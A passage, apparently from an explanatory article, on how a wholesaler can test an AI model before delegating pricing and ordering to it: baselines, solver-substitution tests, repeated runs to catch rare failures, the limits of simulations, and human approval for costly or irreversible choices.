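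The wholesaler then needs a reference strategy. For three products over four weeks, a program may be able to find the exact optimum. A model that misses it should not be assumed to do well with 300 products, and even one that finds it may still fail on the larger problem. For the full business, the reference can be a few fixed rules, an ordinary solver or last year's decisions by staff. If the model does worse than the fixed rules, the wholesaler has a good reason not to delegate the task to it.

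A substitution test replaces some of the model's decisions with a solver's to measure how much more the wholesaler could earn. Suppose the wholesaler earns $100,000 in a simulated year when the model makes every choice, $140,000 when a solver sets only the orders, $105,000 when a solver sets only the prices, and $170,000 when a solver sets both. Buying a pricing solver first would lose money if it costs $10,000 a year, because it would add only $5,000. Once a solver handles the orders, the pricing solver would add $30,000. The wholesaler should therefore use a solver for the orders first and then test the prices again.

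A single good run is weak evidence that a model is reliable. If a model ruins the firm in one run out of ten, there is a 59% chance that five trial runs will include no ruin. The wholesaler would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It should repeat the runs whenever it changes the model or the harness.

Simulated runs can mislead too, even when there are many of them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It is safer to let the model make recommendations alongside staff for a while before it controls any money. Microsoft plans something similar with a Boston hospital, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent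 ones.

The wholesaler can then divide the work among a solver, the model and a person. A solver suits choices that recur in situations someone can list and measure, as in Bellman language models, or that involve a large exact calculation. The model can read contracts, collect prices and answer customers. A person should approve choices that are expensive to undo, whose results appear late, or that depend on goals nobody has fully written down. Sumner divided the work on Bun similarly. The compiler and the tests found errors, Claude wrote and corrected the code, and Sumner chose the overall approach and decided when the new version was ready to replace the old one.
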